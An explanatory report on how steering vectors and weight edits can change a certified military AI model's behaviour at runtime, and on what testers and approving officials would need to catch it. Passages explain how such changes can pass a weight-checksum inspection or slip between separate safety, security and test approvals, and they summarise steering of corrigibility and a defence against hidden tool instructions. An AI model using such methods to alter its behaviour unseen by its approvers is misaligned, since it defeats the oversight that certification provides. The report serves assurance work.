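# Assuring runtime changes to the behaviour of certified military AI systems

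## What it means to certify a military AI system

Armed forces test and approve a fixed version of a weapon or piece of software before they put it into service. Certification is a loose name for these approvals. They apply to a certified baseline, which is the exact combination of hardware, code, model weights, settings and permitted uses that testers examined and officials accepted.

Engineers can deliberately change how a fielded AI model behaves after it has been approved, without retraining it and releasing a new version. This is called runtime modification. One method, steering, adds a list of numbers to the model's internal calculations while it runs. Another, model editing, alters a small part of the model's stored numbers. No official regime written for either method has come to light, so anyone assessing how such a change affects an approval has to reason from rules written for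 other kinds of change.

Suppose a navy installs an AI model in a warship's operations room, where officers monitor the sensors and direct the weapons. The model classifies contacts (the boats, ships and aircraft that the sensors detect) and drafts a short threat assessment of each one for the officers on watch. It passes its tests and the navy approves it. Some months into a deployment, the crew notice that it is too quick to classify small boats as hostile. Fishing skiffs that approach at speed appear on the screen as probable attackers. The engineers could retrain the model, but the new version would have to pass its own tests, and the ship is at sea. They instead propose using a steering vector, the list of numbers used in steering, to make the model more cautious about calling contacts hostile. Officers who trust the model may fire on fishermen if it remains too quick to call boats hostile,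 or recognise a real attack too late if it becomes too cautious.

### The approvals and who grants them

No single certificate covers a military AI system. Safety certification deals with accidents. For aircraft, a military airworthiness authority issues an airworthiness approval stating that a particular configuration is safe to fly. For equipment in general, US programmes follow Military Standard 882E, which sets out how to list hazards and rate each by the severity and probability of a mishap. A programme manager can accept the smaller risks that remain, while more senior officials decide on the larger ones.

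A security authorisation attests that a system is well enough protected against intrusion to run on a military network. The authorising official who signs it accepts the remaining security risk.

Test and evaluation, the military process of measuring whether a system works and is safe, produces evidence that others use to make decisions. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a chapter of a study for the US Department of the Air Force, describes the two traditional parts of test and evaluation. Developmental testing checks a system against the technical specifications in its contract. Operational testing measures whether representative personnel can accomplish the mission with the system, in conditions as close to combat as the testers can arrange. The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation approves the operational test plans of the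 largest programmes. In December 2024 that office issued *DoDM 5000.101* (2024), a U.S. Department of Defense manual for AI-enabled and autonomous systems.

A weapons review checks whether forces can lawfully use a new or modified weapon. In the United States, the military departments must ensure that their lawyers carry it out. The review draws on test results. Callahan (2025), in *The Practical Role of 'Test and Evaluation' in Military AI*, argues that the useful question for an AI system is whether its owners can prove that it does its task, in its specific context, consistently with the law of armed conflict. Callahan works for Scale AI, which has a commercial interest in AI testing, but the argument holds regardless, because a lawyer who reviews a target classifier needs to know how often it mistakes civilians for combatants, and only testing can supply that.

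Certain autonomous weapons also need senior review under the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023). Before formal development begins, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the weapon. Before fielding, the same officials must approve it again, except that the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. The reviewers verify, among other things, that commanders and operators can exercise appropriate human judgement over the use of force and that a legal review is complete. The deputy secretary can waive senior review in cases of urgent military need. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026 requires the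 Pentagon to notify Congress of any waiver.

Outsiders know little about how senior review works in practice. In 2019, before the current directive came out, a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet been required to undergo it (Breaking Defense, 2023). DefenseScoop, in *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), still found the department "largely unforthcoming" about which weapons the process has covered. So there is no public precedent for how the reviewers would treat a weapon whose model had changed since they approved it.

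The different approvals do not combine into one judgement. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) comes from the Pentagon's AI office and two research organisations that work for it. It notes that performance testing, safety evaluation, security authorisation and ethics review traditionally run in isolation, each against its own checklist. In one of its scenarios, a penetration-testing team looks for familiar software flaws in a robot, while a safety board confirms that its mechanical parts are reliable. The robot looks acceptable to both, but neither checks whether subtly altered sensor data could cause its AI model to make an unsafe manoeuvre.

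The ship's steering vector could get through the same gap. The security office might see it as a small data file from a trusted supplier, the safety board as an adjustment to an advisory display, and the test agency as a setting on a model that has already passed. Kapusta and colleagues do not discuss steering, so this extends their argument, but nothing in the separate checklists they describe would obviously stop the vector.

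### Autonomous weapons, semi-autonomous weapons and decision support

The approvals a system needs depend on its category, which the US directive defines by a human's role in choosing targets.

An autonomous weapon can, once activated, select and engage targets without further action by an operator. It still counts as autonomous if an operator supervises it and can stop it. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. A specific group could be a particular flotilla of enemy vessels, but not a general class such as one model of tank. The weapon's software may still find, track and identify potential targets, alert the operator to them and time the shot, as long as the operator decides what to engage.

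Decision-support tools give people information or recommendations. They are not weapon systems, so the directive's requirements for senior review and testing do not apply to them. However, a decision aid on a military network still needs a security authorisation, and the 2024 test manual, as worded, covers AI-enabled systems in general, including decision-support tools.

Under the directive, semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode do not need senior review. Some autonomous weapons are also exempt, including operator-supervised weapons that defend a crewed ship against sudden or massed attack by engaging equipment rather than people. The Congressional Research Service describes the review more loosely than the directive does, saying it also covers some semi-autonomous systems.

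Where the ship's model falls depends on what the navy connects it to:

| How the navy installs the model | Likely category |
|---|---|
| It puts assessments on a screen and has no link to the weapons | Decision support, outside the directive |
| It forms part of the weapon system and cues contacts to an operator, who selects the target | Semi-autonomous weapon |
| Its "hostile" label can release a weapon with no further human choice | Autonomous weapon |

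These are unofficial readings of the definitions. The model's files and the steering vector could each be the same in all three rows.

The boundaries are also unsettled in practice. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* gives the example of the Altius drone, made by the US company Anduril. The drone can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself, and Anduril has marketed it as having a human supervisor who can intervene. Yet in a 2023 interview the company's chief executive said an operator makes the final decision on each engagement. Design choices and operating procedure thus make the drone a semi-autonomous weapon, although it could be an autonomous one.

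The boundary between weapons and decision support is also disputed. *Defining Autonomy*, by two analysts at the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that software which selects targets and directs munitions is itself a weapon system. Its proposed definition covers any agent, in a munition or in software, that can select and engage targets without further human intervention. The ship's model would fall outside that definition because officers make every decision. But the paper also wants the directive to cover any agent whose actions can lead to a kill, which might well include a model that drafts threat assessments. The proposal would change the current rule and has no legal weight yet, but it may matter soon. On 5 June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and annual reviews after that. A week later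 Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked the defence secretary how the department would contain the risks of a revision that sped up fielding or compressed testing. No revised text had been published by early December, so the 2023 version is still the one to use.

### What was tested is what runs

All these approvals rest on the assumption that the system in service is the one the testers examined. The traditional Air Force sequence, as the National Academies describe it, is an example. A system that fails developmental testing goes back to its engineers. One that passes moves on to operational testing, and if it passes that too, it is cleared for the field. Some years later it may reach full operational capability, the milestone that marks the end of its development and testing. It is then used for decades on the basis of those earlier tests.

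This works reasonably well for ordinary software. A conventional program is a list of instructions that people wrote and other people can read. Given the same inputs, settings and starting state, it normally does the same thing each time, so passing a test in the laboratory is good evidence of how it will behave on the ship. Its behaviour changes when somebody changes the code or the settings, which leaves a trace such as a new version number or a file that no longer matches the approved copy. Engineers can usually work out which functions a change affects and repeat the tests for those functions.

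AI models are hard to certify even when nobody modifies them. Kapusta and colleagues note that a small disturbance in the input can produce a chaotic change in the output, and that there is typically no formal theory to guarantee behaviour between the tested cases. They contrast this with deterministic software, perhaps too sharply, since nobody tests a large conventional program exhaustively either. But an engineer can read a conventional program and reason about the cases the tests missed. The National Academies committee went further and concluded that the established processes, which had served most Air Force weapons well for 70 years, "consequently fail" when applied to AI.

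The committee's remedy is a cycle in which operators record the cases where a model goes wrong, engineers retrain it on those cases, testers check the new model against old and new conditions, and the improved version goes back to the field. The committee also noted that forward units often lack the high-bandwidth links this cycle needs. The ship has the same problem, which is why a small vector that engineers could send in a short message looks attractive. But the cycle keeps the old assumption, though in a faster form, because every retrained model is a new version that somebody can test and number, while runtime modification has no built-in point for doing this.

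### Weights, activations and inference

A modern AI model consists largely of weights, which are numbers set by training. There are often many billions of them, stored in files much as a program is. Running the trained model on an input is called inference. The computer turns the input, such as a radar track or a paragraph of text, into numbers and passes them through a series of layers. Each layer combines the numbers it receives with its own weights and passes the results, called activations, to the next. The computer calculates new activations for every input and keeps them only as long as the computation needs them. The last layer's results become the output, such as a score for each category or for each word that might come next in a sentence.

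A toy version of the ship's model shows why the distinction matters. Suppose that one activation measures how fast a boat is closing and another measures how much it looks like a fishing vessel, and that for a certain skiff they come to 0.8 and 0.3. The final layer has two weights, 2 for closing speed and −1 for fishing appearance, and the model reports "hostile" when the total is above 1. The skiff scores

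2 × 0.8 − 1 × 0.3 = 1.3

and the model calls it hostile. Now the engineers add a steering vector of (−0.2, +0.2) to the two activations, which makes them 0.6 and 0.5. The score becomes

2 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.5 = 0.7

and the label disappears. The radar picture is the same and the weights are still 2 and −1. In a real model each layer has thousands of activations and few of them have a meaning as tidy as "closing speed", so the effect of adding a vector is much harder to foresee than this sum suggests.

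Even without steering, a model with the same weights can give different outputs. Many language models choose each word partly by chance, and rewording an instruction can change the answer. Testers can account for chance by running the same case many times, and they can record the instructions they used. But the tests cannot include a steering vector that engineers create afterwards.

The vector has to be stored in a settings file or in the program that runs the model, so a thorough inspection of the whole system could find it. Inspecting only the model would miss it, because a technician who compared the weights on the ship with the approved copy would find them identical. If the engineers had edited the model instead, some of the stored weights would differ and the comparison would fail.

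## How a model's behaviour is changed while it runs

Although only model editing touches the stored weights, engineers can often get much the same change in behaviour from either method.

### Making a steering vector

Language models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token the model keeps a long list of activations, and every layer adds its results to the values in that list before the next layer uses them. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. Anything someone adds to it at one layer carries forward to later layers.

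To make a steering vector, engineers need two sets of example texts that differ in the behaviour they want to change and in as little else as possible. On the ship, one set might contain assessments that treat an ambiguous small boat cautiously, and the other might contain assessments of the same boats that call them hostile at once. The engineers run the model on both sets, record the activations at one layer and average them within each set. The steering vector v is the cautious average minus the hasty average. They then attach a hook, a short piece of code that intercepts the activations at that layer. Whenever the model runs, the hook replaces the activations h with

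h' = h + αv

where α is a strength that the engineers choose. A negative α pushes the model the other way.

Suppose the layer has only two activations. The cautious examples average (1, 3) and the hasty ones (2, 1), so v = (1, 3) − (2, 1) = (−1, 2). A new contact produces h = (2, 1). With α = 0.5,

h' = (2, 1) + 0.5 × (−1, 2) = (1.5, 2)

A later part of the model subtracts the second number from the first and labels the contact hostile if the result is above zero. Without steering, the result is 2 − 1 = 1, so it labels the contact hostile. Steering changes the result to 1.5 − 2 = −0.5, so it no longer applies that label.

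For this contact, the label flips once α exceeds one third. A contact with more evidence against it, say h = (4, 1), scores 3 without steering and 1.5 with it, so it stays hostile. In a model this simple, the vector subtracts 1.5 from every score, so the engineers could have achieved the same effect by raising the threshold for "hostile" from 0 to 1.5. A real attacker that scored 1.2 would lose its "hostile" label along with the skiffs. In a real model, many more layers process the altered activations, so the size of the shift varies from one input to the next.

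The method took shape in 2023, when Turner, Thiergart and colleagues published *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*. They needed only one pair of prompts. They subtracted the activations for "Hate" from those for "Love" and added the result, a steering vector, to the model's activations while it continued the sentence "I hate you because". The steered model wrote "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever". They called the technique activation addition and compared the vectors to "virtual bias terms". A bias is a constant that a layer adds to its results whatever the input, and a steering vector works like an extra bias that was not learned in training.

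A single pair of prompts also differs in ways that have nothing to do with the target behaviour. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, averaged over hundreds of pairs to cancel out these accidents. Each pair was the same multiple-choice question with a different answer letter at the end, one letter showing the behaviour and the other its opposite. Their vector is

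v = (1/N) × Σ [a(p, c₊) − a(p, c₋)]

where N is the number of pairs, p is a question, c₊ and c₋ are the two answers, and a( ) is the list of activations at the chosen layer when the model reads the answer letter. They added the vector at every token after the user's prompt. One of their tests concerned corrigibility, meaning a model's willingness to let people correct or change it. The larger of their two main test models gave the corrigible answer an average probability of 0.57 without steering, 0.83 with the vector added and 0.45 with it subtracted.

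*Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) sets out a broader programme in which researchers both read and control high-level concepts, such as honesty, through a model's activations. According to *Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (2026), its contribution to steering was to use the direction along which activations vary most under contrasting inputs, instead of a plain difference between prompts.

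### Choosing the layer and the strength

Engineers find the layer by trial. Panickssery and colleagues tried every layer of two versions of Llama 2, an open model from Meta, on 50 questions that they had not used to build the vector. The effect peaked around layer 13 in the smaller version and usually at layer 14 or 15 in the larger. The activations for the two kinds of answer began to separate about a third of the way through the network, so a vector taken from an earlier layer would have captured little of that difference. A change made at a very late layer leaves the model little computation in which to act on it.

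The strength, α, needs as much care. A weak push may do nothing, and Panickssery and colleagues capped theirs because stronger ones degraded the text. A larger α also does not always produce more of the same behaviour. *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) describes a single vector trained to steer a model towards four different tasks at four different strengths. Approving a vector without specifying α would therefore give little assurance about what the model will do.

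*From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) describes a careful version of the procedure. It takes the average activation on test items where a model derailed, subtracts the average on the other items, and adds the result at layer 40 for every token. Half of the 100 items are used to compute the vector and the other half to test it. The model always picks its highest-scoring token, so random sampling does not affect the comparison. The experiment also includes a run with α = 0, in which the steering code is in place but adds nothing. If that run's outputs differ from the original ones, the serving software (the program that runs the model and answers requests) caused the difference. The ship's engineers would need the same control to separate the effect of their vector from the effect of installing it.

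Later methods vary the basic step of adding a vector to the activations. *Angular Steering* (2025) rotates the activations instead. *Deployable Per-Instance Multi-Layer Activation Steering for Large Language Models* (2026) selects which layers to steer for each input, because steering a fixed set can turn a correct answer into a wrong one. *UniSteer* (2026) replaces the separate vector for each behaviour with one auxiliary model, trained to turn a plain-language description of the desired behaviour into a change in the activations. These methods may steer better, but they are harder to test. Testers can examine a fixed vector at a fixed layer as a single object, but a method that computes a new change for each input or written request has to be tested as a system in its own right.

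### Steering only some inputs

Plain steering acts on everything the model reads. A vector that makes the ship's model cautious about skiffs would also make it cautious about frigates and incoming missiles. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, added a switch:

h' = h + f(s) × αv

Here s is a similarity score between 0 and 1 that measures how closely the activations point along a second vector, c, which stands for a kind of input. Engineers make c much as they make v, from examples that do and do not belong to that kind. The function f returns 1 if s is above a threshold θ and 0 otherwise, so the model is either steered at full strength or left alone. (At some layers the comparison works better the other way round, with steering below the threshold.)

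With the numbers used above, let c = (1, 0) stand for "small boat" and let the threshold θ be 0.7. The contact h = (2, 1) has a similarity of about 0.89 to c, so the hook adds the vector. A contact with h = (1, 2) has a similarity of about 0.45, so the hook leaves it unchanged. If the condition is met while the model is writing, the hook keeps adding the vector for the rest of the text. Lee and colleagues used the method for rules such as refusing any question that is not about legal advice. A computer search finds the best layer and threshold for c, and most of their experiments take under an hour to repeat.

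The switch limits when the change applies, but it can also fail. If the ship's model did not recognise a skiff as a small boat, the vector would stay off and the old fault would return. If the model mistook a fast attack craft for a small boat, it would be more cautious in the situation where caution is most dangerous. *AlphaSteer* (2025), which steers models towards refusing harmful requests, replaces the switch with a learned constraint meant to leave ordinary requests unaffected.

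*CounterSteer* (2026) defends against instructions that an attacker has hidden in a web page or file the model fetches through a software tool. The serving software already tracks which tokens came from a tool, so the hook can act on those tokens only, without a recognition step. It subtracts a direction associated with obeying such instructions, then rescales the activations to their original length so that only their direction changes. In the worked example, this rescaling would turn (1.5, 2) into about (1.34, 1.79).

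When an input contained no tool results, the model's output was byte-for-byte identical with and without the hook. This helps in testing a modified model, because earlier test results still hold for every input the hook does not touch. When a tool result is present, the hook can affect what the model writes. It never alters the generated tokens directly, but the model computes them from the steered activations of the preceding text.

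### Steering through learned features

Engineers can get a direction from a sparse autoencoder as well as from contrasting examples. A sparse autoencoder is a second neural network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Some of these features correspond to things people can name, such as a language or a topic. Engineers steer with a feature by turning it up or down, which amounts to using its direction as v. This method appeals to an approving official because the vector comes with a label, though the label is somebody's interpretation of when the feature appears.

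*From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026), which compares steering with older ways of adapting a model, reports mixed results for sparse autoencoders. One evaluation it cites found that their features steer less well than a simple difference of averages, and later work improved the results by choosing the features better. Steering may also not need a second network like the autoencoder. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) points out that a single neuron already adds one fixed vector to the residual stream whenever it is active. Shone and Dunlap selected neurons by the passages that activate them most and used their fixed vectors for steering. The neurons steered open models about as well as trained methods did, without training or labelled examples.

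### Editing the weights

The first work on model editing dealt with facts. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) investigated where a language model stores knowledge such as the fact that the Space Needle is in Seattle. They scrambled the model's representation of the subject so that the model no longer gave the right answer, then restored the original activations one place at a time to see which brought the answer back. Much of the effect came from the middle layers at the last token of the subject's name, particularly from their feed-forward modules, which process each token separately.

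Their editing method, Rank-One Model Editing or ROME, treats the second weight matrix in such a module as a lookup table. The matrix receives a key, which is a list of numbers representing the subject, and returns a value that represents what the model knows about it. To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME replaces the matrix W with

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k∗)ᵀ

- k∗ is the key for the subject. ROME averages it over 50 short random texts that end in "Space Needle", so that it does not depend on one particular sentence.
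- v∗ is the new value (unrelated to the steering vector v). ROME searches for the list of numbers that makes the model most likely to answer "Paris", with a penalty for changing what kind of thing the model takes the Space Needle to be.
- C summarises which keys the layer commonly receives, estimated from a sample of Wikipedia text. Multiplying by its inverse, C⁻¹, shapes the change so that it disturbs other stored facts as little as possible.
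- Λ is the correction to the output, (v∗ − Wk∗) divided by the number (C⁻¹k∗)ᵀk∗. The division ensures that the edited matrix turns k∗ into exactly v∗.
- The raised T turns a column of numbers into a row. A column multiplied by a row gives a matrix of rank one, the simplest kind of change to a matrix, hence the method's name.

For example, suppose W returns every key unchanged and C has no effect. The key of the fact to be edited is k∗ = (1, 0) and its new value is v∗ = (0, 1). The correction is Λ = (0, 1) − (1, 0) = (−1, 1), and the edit adds Λ to the output in proportion to the first number of the key. The key (1, 0) now returns (0, 1), as intended. The key (0, 1), which does not overlap with (1, 0), still returns (0, 1). But the key (0.5, 1), which used to return itself, now returns (0, 1.5). This change is unintended and happens because (0.5, 1) overlaps with (1, 0).

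ROME would be suitable for correcting a fact that the ship's model had wrong, such as which navy operates a certain class of patrol boat. Being too quick to call boats hostile is a tendency, not a fact, but researchers have also tried editing judgements. *CounterMoral* (2026) applies ROME and other editors to a model's moral judgements, using the words that describe an action in place of a subject's name.

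For any key k, the matrix that ROME produces returns Wk + sΛ, where s = (C⁻¹k∗)ᵀk is a number that measures how closely k resembles the edited key. The layer therefore adds a fixed vector to its usual output at a strength set by the input, which is the steering formula with s in place of α. Engineers could also store a constant steering vector permanently as a change to a layer's bias. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) derives a general correspondence between weight edits and steering, which holds for small changes but may fail for large ones. *Steer2Edit* (2026) uses steering vectors to work out edits to a model's individual components.

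A recent edit brought this overlap into public debate. *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (Takehi, Teoh and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers at MIT asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to improve the mathematics of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small open model, without training it. Astra changed 0.016% of the weights, or roughly 130,000 numbers, and the model's score on a standard mathematics test rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. Before the edit, the model repeated itself until it ran out of space on 93% of the questions, and the edit mostly fixed this. *'Like gene editing for neural networks'* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Astra took 80 runs of its own code and about 20 hours to find the change, including nearly five hours lost to a service outage.

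Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"*, replied that Astra had in effect rediscovered steering. They showed that its edit pushes the activations along one fixed direction, with a strength that depends on the activations. Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, got the same improvement from a steering vector, and also from an edit that changed an eighth as many weights and took minutes to compute. On this evidence, Wang and colleagues are right about the mechanism. This matters for certification because it means engineers can often choose whether a change in behaviour will show up in a check of the weights.

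### Other ways to change a model's behaviour

Steering and editing are two of several ways to change a model's behaviour, which Ostermann and colleagues distinguish by what each one acts on. Fine-tuning, which is further training on new examples, changes the weights and therefore the whole range of things the model tends to do. A prompt changes the input, and so the point from which the model starts. Steering changes the computation partway through.

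A system prompt is a standing instruction that the software places before every input, such as "treat small boats as civilian unless they show weapons". In a retrieval system, the software looks up relevant documents and adds them to the input, so a new document in the collection can change an answer. An adapter is a small set of extra weights, trained in advance, that engineers load alongside the original ones and can swap for another. Changing any of these on a fielded model is a runtime modification, as are steering and editing. Fine-tuning, by contrast, normally produces a new version of the model. A model that learns in operation updates itself from the data it receives, and nobody decides on the individual changes.

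The methods can also be combined. In the corrigibility test, a system prompt that asked for the behaviour raised its average probability from 0.57 to 0.79, and Panickssery and colleagues reached 0.93 by adding the vector. Testing the prompt and the vector separately would not have measured their combined effect.

The table compares these methods. A checksum is a short code computed from a file's contents, and in practice any change to the file changes the code. The entries on reversibility largely follow Ostermann and colleagues, who do not cover retrieval, editing or learning in operation. The remaining entries are inferences from how each method works.

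| Method | What it alters | How long it lasts | Can it be undone exactly? | Would a checksum of the approved weights file reveal it? | Who can do it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | Activations | While the hook is active | Yes, for new inputs | No | Whoever controls the serving software, and sometimes its users |
| Conditional steering | Activations, on matching inputs | While the hook is active and the condition is met | Yes, for new inputs | No | As for steering |
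| Model editing | A small part of the weights | Until reversed | Yes, from a saved copy | Yes, if the edit is saved to the file | Whoever can write to the weights |
| System prompt | Standing text in the input | Until somebody changes it | Yes, for new inputs | No | Administrators, and sometimes users |
| Retrieved documents | Reference text in the input | As long as the document is in the library | Yes, for new inputs | No | Whoever can add to the library |
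| Swapped adapter | Extra weights beside the originals | While loaded | Yes, by unloading it | No, unless somebody merges it into the file | Whoever can load files, once a team has trained it |
| Fine-tuning | Many or all weights | Until replaced | Only from a saved copy | Yes | A team with data and computing power |
| Learning in operation | Weights, repeatedly | It accumulates | Only from a saved copy | Yes, after each saved update | The system itself, and anyone who can influence its data |

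Switching off a steering vector restores the model's original computation, but an assessment the model wrote under steering may still be in the conversation and influence its next assessment. Subtracting an edit from the weights can leave small rounding differences, so restoring a saved copy of the original weights is safer. A technician could edit the weights in memory after loading them, and the file on disk would still pass its integrity check.

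An edit may be detectable even without an approved copy for comparison. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) shows that the regular pattern a rank-one change leaves in a matrix can identify the edited layer. Steering does not leave such a pattern in the weights.

### Use outside the laboratory

*vLLM Hook v1* (2026) describes a plug-in that adds steering to vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, so steering no longer needs special laboratory code. A configuration sets the steering method, vector, strength and layers, and an individual request can override them. Two officers could therefore put the same question to the same model on the same server and get answers steered in different ways. Ostermann and colleagues warn that changing a model's behaviour while it runs makes it harder to establish who or what was responsible for an output. To reconstruct an incident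 on the ship, investigators would need a record of the steering settings for each request as well as the model's version number.

A vector also depends on the model it came from. *Neural FOXP2* (2026), which steers a model towards a particular language, ties its intervention to the exact saved weights, the component that splits text into tokens, and the position of the hook. If any of these changes, engineers must recompute the intervention. A navy that installed a routine update to its model would have to recompute every vector in use.

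There is little public evidence of steering in working products. ZenML's *Building an Interpretability Playground with Activation Steering* describes a system that lets people type in a concept and chat with an open model steered towards it, but the system is a demonstration and nobody relies on its answers.

No public record shows an armed force steering or editing a model in service. Armed forces seldom publish such details, so the lack of a record is weak evidence that none has done it. The nearest published work comes from suppliers. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, 2026), written by staff of the company EdgeRunner AI, reports an experimental weight edit that made a military-tuned model refuse fewer questions. It does not report that anyone fielded the edited version. Alias Robotics advertises steering services and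 names defence agencies among the intended customers, but this does not show that any agency has bought them.

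## How predictable steered and edited models are

Before the navy switches on a vector that makes its model more cautious, the officials who approved the model will want to know whether the vector makes it less ready to call small boats hostile, and whether it does so for every small boat, because one failure could kill people. They will also want to know whether the vector leaves other tasks unaffected, such as recognising an incoming missile, and whether it keeps working when engineers add a second vector or edit a fact in the model. Researchers have tested each of these properties, mostly on open language models with 2 billion to 14 billion weights, which are much smaller than the leading commercial models.

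### Averages and individual inputs

Early studies of steering, such as the corrigibility test described above, mostly reported averages, which can hide failures. Suppose a vector lowers the hostility scores of six skiffs by 3 points each and raises the scores of four others by 2 points each. The average falls by 1 point, so the vector seems to work, even though it has made the fault worse for four of the ten skiffs.

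Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, found this pattern in real models. They built vectors from 40 sets of multiple-choice questions, each about one trait or behaviour, and tested them on versions of Llama 2 and Qwen 1.5, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. They ran each question with the vector at seven strengths between −1.5 and 1.5, recorded how strongly the model preferred the target answer to its opposite, and fitted a straight line to the results. An upward slope means the vector works as intended on that question. For every behaviour, some lines sloped downwards, so the vector pushed the model the wrong way on those questions. For several behaviours, this happened on almost half of the questions.

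Some of the variation came from how the answers were labelled, not from the behaviour itself. Certain vectors worked better when the target answer was labelled A and others when it was labelled B, even though Tan and colleagues had shuffled the labels. The ship's vector could similarly depend on an incidental detail of how the sensors format a contact report. More encouragingly, vectors that worked under the original prompt generally still worked, though less strongly, when the researchers added text that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. The behaviours that responded to steering were also largely the same in both models.

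Engineers may be able to spot an unreliable vector before they use it. Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, studied 36 similar question sets on Llama 2 and found that vectors were less reliable when the difference in activations varied in direction from one pair of examples to another. They were also less reliable when the two groups of examples overlapped along the direction of the vector. For example, a vector made from cautious and hasty texts would be more reliable if the texts in each group lay close to their group's average than if they were spread out, even if the averages were the same. These are correlations across behaviours in one small model, so engineers can use them to reject a vector but not to approve one.

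How well steering works also depends on the behaviour being steered. In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) made 36 vectors for writing styles and tuned the layer and strength of each on two open models. Both models readily adopted a formal tone or broke their answers into steps, but neither could reliably write in rhyme or in "if … then" sentences. Traits that apply throughout a text responded better than traits that appear only at certain points. Many vectors lost much of their effect when applied to summaries and emails instead of the general questions used for tuning, while the vector for tweet style became much stronger. A vector tuned on sample assessments ashore could likewise be weaker or stronger on live contacts.

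Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *FaithSteer-BENCH*, tested vectors under conditions closer to real use. They chose one strength for each vector and kept it fixed, as a navy would have to, while they varied the prompts. A vector had to control the behaviour, preserve the model's general abilities, and keep its effect under stress, for instance when the prompt gave the model a role to play. For questions about refusing requests, they published verdicts on two ways of making vectors in four models. All eight combinations failed the control test, which requires a high score, a clear improvement and little variation between questions. One vector failed even though it raised the average probability of the target answer from 0.42 to 0.58. Vectors made by averaging differences between examples did better on the other tests. They preserved general abilities in all four models and kept their effect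 under stress in one.

The most dramatic stress-test result comes from Ding and colleagues, who rewrote questions in Base64, an encoding that turns text into a string of letters and digits. On questions about hallucination, the score of one steered Llama 2 model fell from 0.78 to 0.49. This result needs some caution because nearly all the scores in the test ended close to 0.5, about what guessing between two answers would give. These small models may have been unable to read the encoded questions, with or without steering.

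### Side effects

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) was an early attempt to measure the side effects of steering a commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet. The researchers took 29 features from a sparse autoencoder, most of them related to social bias or politics, and turned each one up and down. For all 29 features, the model's score on a general knowledge test barely changed at strengths between −5 and 5 but dropped sharply outside that range.

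Within the range, the features did not always have the effects their labels suggested. Turning up a feature that responds to discussions of gender bias raised the model's gender bias score by 10%, but also raised its age bias score by 13%. A feature for anti-abortion views increased the share of anti-immigration answers by about 22%, while a feature about immigration itself increased it by only 4%. Two features, one for neutrality and one for considering multiple perspectives, reduced bias in all nine categories tested, and the second did so without lowering accuracy.

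Goyal and Daumé, two researchers at the University of Maryland, distinguish several meanings of "leaving other behaviour alone". A steered model should keep its fluency and its unrelated abilities. It should also keep the behaviours closest to the one engineers are changing, even when conditions change. The ship's model might write as clearly as before and still fail the navy if it became slow to recognise a real attacker, even if only when reports arrived in an unusual format.

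In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) steered three open models towards about 50 behaviours, one at a time, and had another model rate the answers from 1 to 4 on 67 behaviours. They tested each vector on up to 1,920 answers, using 96 prompts at five steering strengths with four attempts at each. Steering towards one behaviour changed another in 33% to 50% of pairs, so the average vector changed 22 to 33 behaviours besides its target. Most of the changes were modest, with a median of 0.20 to 0.25 points. Vectors in random directions changed the scores by only about 0.007 points, so disturbing the model does not by itself explain the side effects.

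One pattern accounted for about 64% of the variation. Steering that made a model take more initiative also tended to make it explain more and write more, and steering towards brevity did the reverse. So a vector meant to make a model more cautious might also lengthen the assessments that officers have to read in a hurry.

The effect of one behaviour on another often depended on which one was steered. In one model, steering towards thoroughness made answers admit uncertainty more often, but steering towards admitting uncertainty made them less thorough. Among pairs of behaviours that affected each other, 18% to 26% had opposite effects like these. A common shortcut is to check whether two vectors point in similar directions, but this similarity is the same whichever behaviour is steered, so it cannot predict opposite effects. It also failed as a safety check, because vectors with little similarity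 to a model's direction for refusal could still change how often the model refused.

Ong and colleagues then tried to forecast side effects without steering the model at all. Their formula is

predicted effect = r · (Wv)

Here v is the steering vector. W is a matrix, learned from the model's ordinary answers, that estimates how a change at the steered layer will look four or five layers later. The direction r indicates another behaviour at that later layer, and the dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results. If W turns v into (0.5, −1) and r is (0.2, 0.6), the prediction is 0.1 − 0.6 = −0.5, so steering should suppress the other behaviour. Among the 10% of effects with the largest predictions, the method got the direction right in 68% to 78% of cases, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common direction. It was worse at identifying which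 effects would be large. The method could help testers decide what to check first, but it would be wrong too often to replace the checks.

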